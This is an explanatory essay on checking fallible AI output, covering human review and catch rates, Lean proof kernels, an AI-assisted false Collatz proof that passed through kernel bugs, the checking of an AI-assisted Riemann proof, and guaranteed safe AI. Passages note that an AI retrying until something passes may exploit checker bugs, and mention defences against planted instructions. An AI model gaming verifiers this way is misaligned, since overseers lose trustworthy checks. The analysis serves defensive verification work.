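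AI has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. In the only randomized trial Sánchez found, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

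These trials compare having an AI with not having one, so they don't test whether a better AI makes its reviewers less useful. Dell'Acqua's experiment does, but it also shows that a large enough improvement in the AI can outweigh the reviewers' loss of attention, as expected from the arithmetic. Recruiters with the perfect AI followed its advice only 85% of the time but were still about ten points more accurate than those with the imperfect AIs.

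### Keeping review effective

Some experimental evidence supports planting errors with known answers in the work people review. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, including test images used to give feedback and determine rewards. A fifth of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of test images showing cancerous cells from a fifth to a half, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images. The change makes people more willing to raise an alarm, so reviewers who get more planted errors may also reject more correct work. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so an organization should probably tell reviewers that some of the errors are tests.

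Planted errors also let a shop measure its catch rate. If reviewers find 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%, which includes the break-even rate of 80%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. In the coding experiment, participants caught one defect 75% of the time and another only 8%.

Another option is to have people review only the cases where the AI is least confident. Suppose the updated refund program is wrong on 5% of requests, and the 20% of requests where it is least confident contain 80% of its errors. Reviewers then see an error in one of every five requests they check instead of one in twenty, which should help them stay alert. If they catch 90% of these errors, they miss errors in 0.4% of all requests, and errors in another 1% get through without review. The total is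 1.4%, compared with 2% when inattentive reviewers check everything, and reviewers check only a fifth as many requests.

The amount of human review a system needs depends on how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems that differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of cases for one and 29.6% for the other to reach the same reliability target. Some ordinary review is also worth keeping. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the US food assistance programme with an AI that flags 60% of the errors it could in principle detect. In the simulation, 17 jurisdictions met their target when only flagged cases were reviewed, and 25 did when ordinary review was added.

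Low-confidence cases are also where the AI's advice is most likely to mislead the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 such questions, and the AI got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but did not significantly raise it where the AI was wrong. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

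It may be better to show reviewers an AI's evidence without its judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on factual claims that an AI was unsure about. Seeing only the evidence the AI had found raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's judgment helped more when it was right but hurt more when it was wrong, with no overall gain. A clearer display alone is not enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking agents helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

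A second independent reviewer can catch many of the errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, and a case is re-examined whenever either objects, together they miss only 16%. If the program is wrong 5% of the time, 0.8% of its decisions would be errors that both reviewers miss. This calculation holds only if the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's decision. A second reviewer also helps less with errors that are hard for everyone to spot. If two people each have an 8% chance of noticing a defect, the chance that at least one of them notices it is only 15%.

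The rule for combining the readings also matters. When cancerous cells were rare, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a single student did, because each student was more likely than not to miss any given one. Acting on any one student's alarm would have caught more, but also raised more false alarms. There is little direct evidence for adding a second person to check an AI. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers than double reading without AI.

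In Lijo's example, it makes sense for a shop to stop reviewing altogether once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low with 95% confidence takes about 350 drafts that reviewers have checked thoroughly and found no errors in.

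## Machine-checked proofs from fallible AI

Human reviewers get tired, and they check less carefully when a system is usually right. A checking program does neither, and for a few kinds of work, especially mathematical proof, people have built checkers that very rarely accept a wrong answer. With such a checker, they can use an AI that fails most of the time, because they can discard the answers the checker rejects.

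### The generator and the checker

Suppose an AI makes many attempts at hard problems, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. A share g of the attempts is correct, and the checker accepts all of these. It also wrongly accepts a share b of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted results that are wrong is then

(1 − g)b / (g + (1 − g)b)

If 1% of a million attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 10,000 correct attempts and 49,500 wrong ones.

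| Attempts that are correct | Bad attempts the checker accepts | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | One in a million | 0.01%, or about one in 10,000 |

Even if the generator were ten times as accurate, nearly a third of the accepted results would still be wrong. With the 5% checker, the generator would have to be right 99.8% of the time for only one in 10,000 accepted results to be wrong, whereas being right 1% of the time is good enough with the strict checker.

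A poor generator mainly uses more computing time. One that is correct 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to produce a correct result, while one that is correct 10% of the time needs ten. A checker that rejected half of the correct results would double the number of attempts needed and roughly double the share of accepted results that are wrong.

The risk of accepting a wrong proof is greater when the statement to be proved is false, because no correct proof exists and anything the checker accepts is wrong. If the 5% checker's mistakes were independent, it would have a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one false proof in 100 attempts. For the strict checker, the chance is 0.01%. A majority vote among language models can also serve as a checker, but it accepts mistakes the models share.

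### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b). The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) follows from rules it already has. A long proof may contain many millions of such steps, and the kernel rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

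The checker's verdict doesn't depend on how the author found the steps. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses of language models, because if a model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Bugs in the tools that search for proofs can't let a false theorem through either, because those tools only produce candidates for the kernel to check. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that Lean can also export a finished proof, so people who distrust one kernel can run another.

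Readers still have to check what the proof assumes and what it proves. An author can skip a hard step with a placeholder, or add an axiom that amounts to the conclusion. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes both. It is harder to catch a theorem that doesn't state what was intended, because its proof can still be valid.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

The kernel has had bugs. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Malicious code running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug to get any theorem accepted, though according to the release notes from Lean (2026), it did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

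A more serious bug came to light the same week. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that contained no placeholders and that Lean accepted. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts an account of the error by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The kernel failed to check one part of certain unusual definitions, and the proof had an invalid expression there. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

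This bug did affect the recommended procedure, according to Lean (2026). The proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug that let it accept an expression used in the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its authors had carried over that part of the official design.

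De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and up-to-date versions would have stopped it. That is fair, but multiplying two small probabilities is a poor way to estimate the risk. The one-in-a-million rate in the table treats bad proofs as random, whereas a kernel with a bug accepts every proof that exploits it. An AI that keeps trying until something passes may find such a proof without anyone intending it to. The safest way to check AI-written proofs is to treat them as if an attacker had written them, and to use several up-to-date checkers that share as little code as possible.

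### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2.

Nobody could have confirmed the result by reading the proof, which is 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge also tried to produce a human-readable version, but it came to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an unreadable "travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

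The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which applies four tests:

1. **The theorem is the right one.** Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
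3. **The code proves that theorem.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the export. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

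People had to judge only the first of these by reading, and the formal statement is a few lines long. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it as part of a larger project. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. People wrote it before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the task easier.

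Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of the checks. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, and the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated computer matched all of the roughly 61.5 billion bytes in the exported file. After the Collatz episode, the checkers that have themselves been proved correct are particularly reassuring, because an ordinary programming mistake could not make them accept a false theorem.

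The theorem's exact wording also limits the result. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions but not for every kind of L-function, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes.

The same procedure works for theorems that people have already proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of agents formalized Andrew Wiles's proof in Lean in just under two weeks. Here too, a comparison tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib.

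A check in Lean has settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to know why. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's proof doesn't explain this at all, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all of its arguments. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, will consider an award only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

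### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 mixed checked and unchecked results. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company posted the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The Xena Project, a blog on Lean and mathematics, counted about 45% of the papers as having Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a figure of about 42% for the main results, from OpenAI's repository.

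A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. The mistake invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) does not specify whether any of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. A complete Lean proof of the faulty argument is very unlikely, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. Any Lean code accompanying the papers would have had to cover other results, follow a different route or prove a different statement.

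The withdrawals are therefore evidence about unchecked papers. Roughly 400 of the 722 papers had no Lean proof. The three withdrawn are less than 1% of those, but that figure counts only fatal errors found within a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers of an unchecked paper have to rely on the model's accuracy or spend weeks checking the argument themselves. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have spared mathematicians much of that work.

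Checking a paper's Lean code doesn't verify everything in the paper, either. The text around a theorem may misdescribe it, exaggerate its importance or cite the wrong work. One of OpenAI's 14 revisions corrected an outdated citation, a kind of error that a proof kernel can't detect.

### Proofs about programs

Programmers can use the same tools to prove that software does what a specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The original proof showed that the C code always behaves as its specification requires. It assumed that the compiler translated the code correctly and that the hardware worked as described, and it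 did not cover the code that starts the system.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In a project that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced in October 2026, Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. An entry point is a place where other software passes data to the library. Developers already had fuzz tests for these entry points, small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned the tests into precise specifications and wrote proofs that the code meets them. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the new version instead.

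A typical theorem is that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Fuzzing cannot try every input, since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs of just 16 bytes, but the proof covers all inputs up to that size. The proofs also apply to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

However, each theorem applies only to single-threaded programs running on a RISC-V processor, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and servers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. Each theorem also covers inputs only up to a certain size. One flaw that the project found in an image decoder appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. A proof limited to one-megabyte inputs could have been correct while the decoder still had that flaw.

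A program can be free of memory errors and still not work. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would meet the specification as long as it never crashed.

### The specification and its purpose

A stronger specification can rule out useless programs that meet a weaker one, but someone has to think of it. For example, a file compression program should be able to restore the original file from the compressed one. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement without saving any space. Similarly, a refund program that rejects every request meets the requirement that it never pay a customer more than the purchase price.

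The shop could also require the program to pay every valid request in full. The shop would then have to define a valid request, including when a package counts as opened and what evidence shows that an item arrived broken. If the definition is wrong, the program will make the same mistake every time, even though it has been proved to follow the rules.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that AI finds more bugs when it is told the rule the software must follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 past bugs in which software broke a rule that its code often left implicit. Claude Mythos 5 had to find an input that triggered each bug. By writing informal proofs, which no machine checked, it found eight bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. An AI agent that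 simply reviewed the code found 11 without being told the rule and 20 when told.

Some of these bugs may have been in the model's training data, so the totals could be too high. The comparison is more trustworthy because the same model faced the same bugs both times. The model had far more trouble recognising what the program was supposed to do than showing that the program didn't do it. Kleppmann also expects the main difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications, though he thinks a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. That seems right for a compression program, but less so for a shop's refund policy. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

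Users may also assume that a proof covers more of a system than it does. SP1 Hypercube is a program that produces evidence that another program ran correctly. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, announced a project with the security company Nethermind to verify all of SP1 Hypercube's core components in Lean. After a bug was discovered, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

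### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The AI can be as opaque and unreliable as the generator in the first table, because its actions take effect only if the verifier approves them.

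For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food, exercise and insulin, with a range for each value that varies between patients. The specification might be that the probability of dangerously low blood sugar is at most one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that the AI's doses keep the probability within that limit for every patient the equations describe.

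A proof about equations protects a patient only if the equations are right. Suppose the proof limits the daily risk to one in a million when they are right, but there is a 1% chance that they omit something important, such as a drug that changes how the body responds to insulin. The best general limit on the daily risk is then one in a million plus 1%. A better proof could cut the one in a million to one in a billion, but the total would still be about 1%.

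Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the real world accurately enough to apply them. Supporters can reply that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of complete, for example by assuming that insulin may act anywhere between half and twice as strongly as usual. A monitor can also switch the pump to a simple, cautious program when readings fall outside the model's range.

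How well that reply works depends on how often people can compare the model with reality. To show with 95% confidence that the equations fail on fewer than one patient-day in a million, researchers would need about three million patient-days without a failure, by the rule of three. With 10,000 patients, that would take 300 days, so the proposal is realistic for a pump, provided that the patients are representative. It is much less realistic for an AI that designs a new organism or manages a crisis unlike any before, because there is no record to test the world model against. But these cases are closer to the dangers people most want a guarantee against.

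Software is an easier place to start because people design the rules a program follows. CaMeL, which limits what planted instructions can make an agent do, gives this sort of guarantee without modelling anything outside the computer. The newsletter on guaranteed safe AI has also shifted toward software. *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, its edition from late 2025, announced a more explicit focus on the security of AI systems.

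FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular large language model generated a particular reply, so a company cannot secretly substitute a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Running the model with these proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running it normally.

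The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Even if they match, a customer who receives a valid proof knows only which model wrote the reply. The reply may still be false, and the model may have followed an attacker's instructions.
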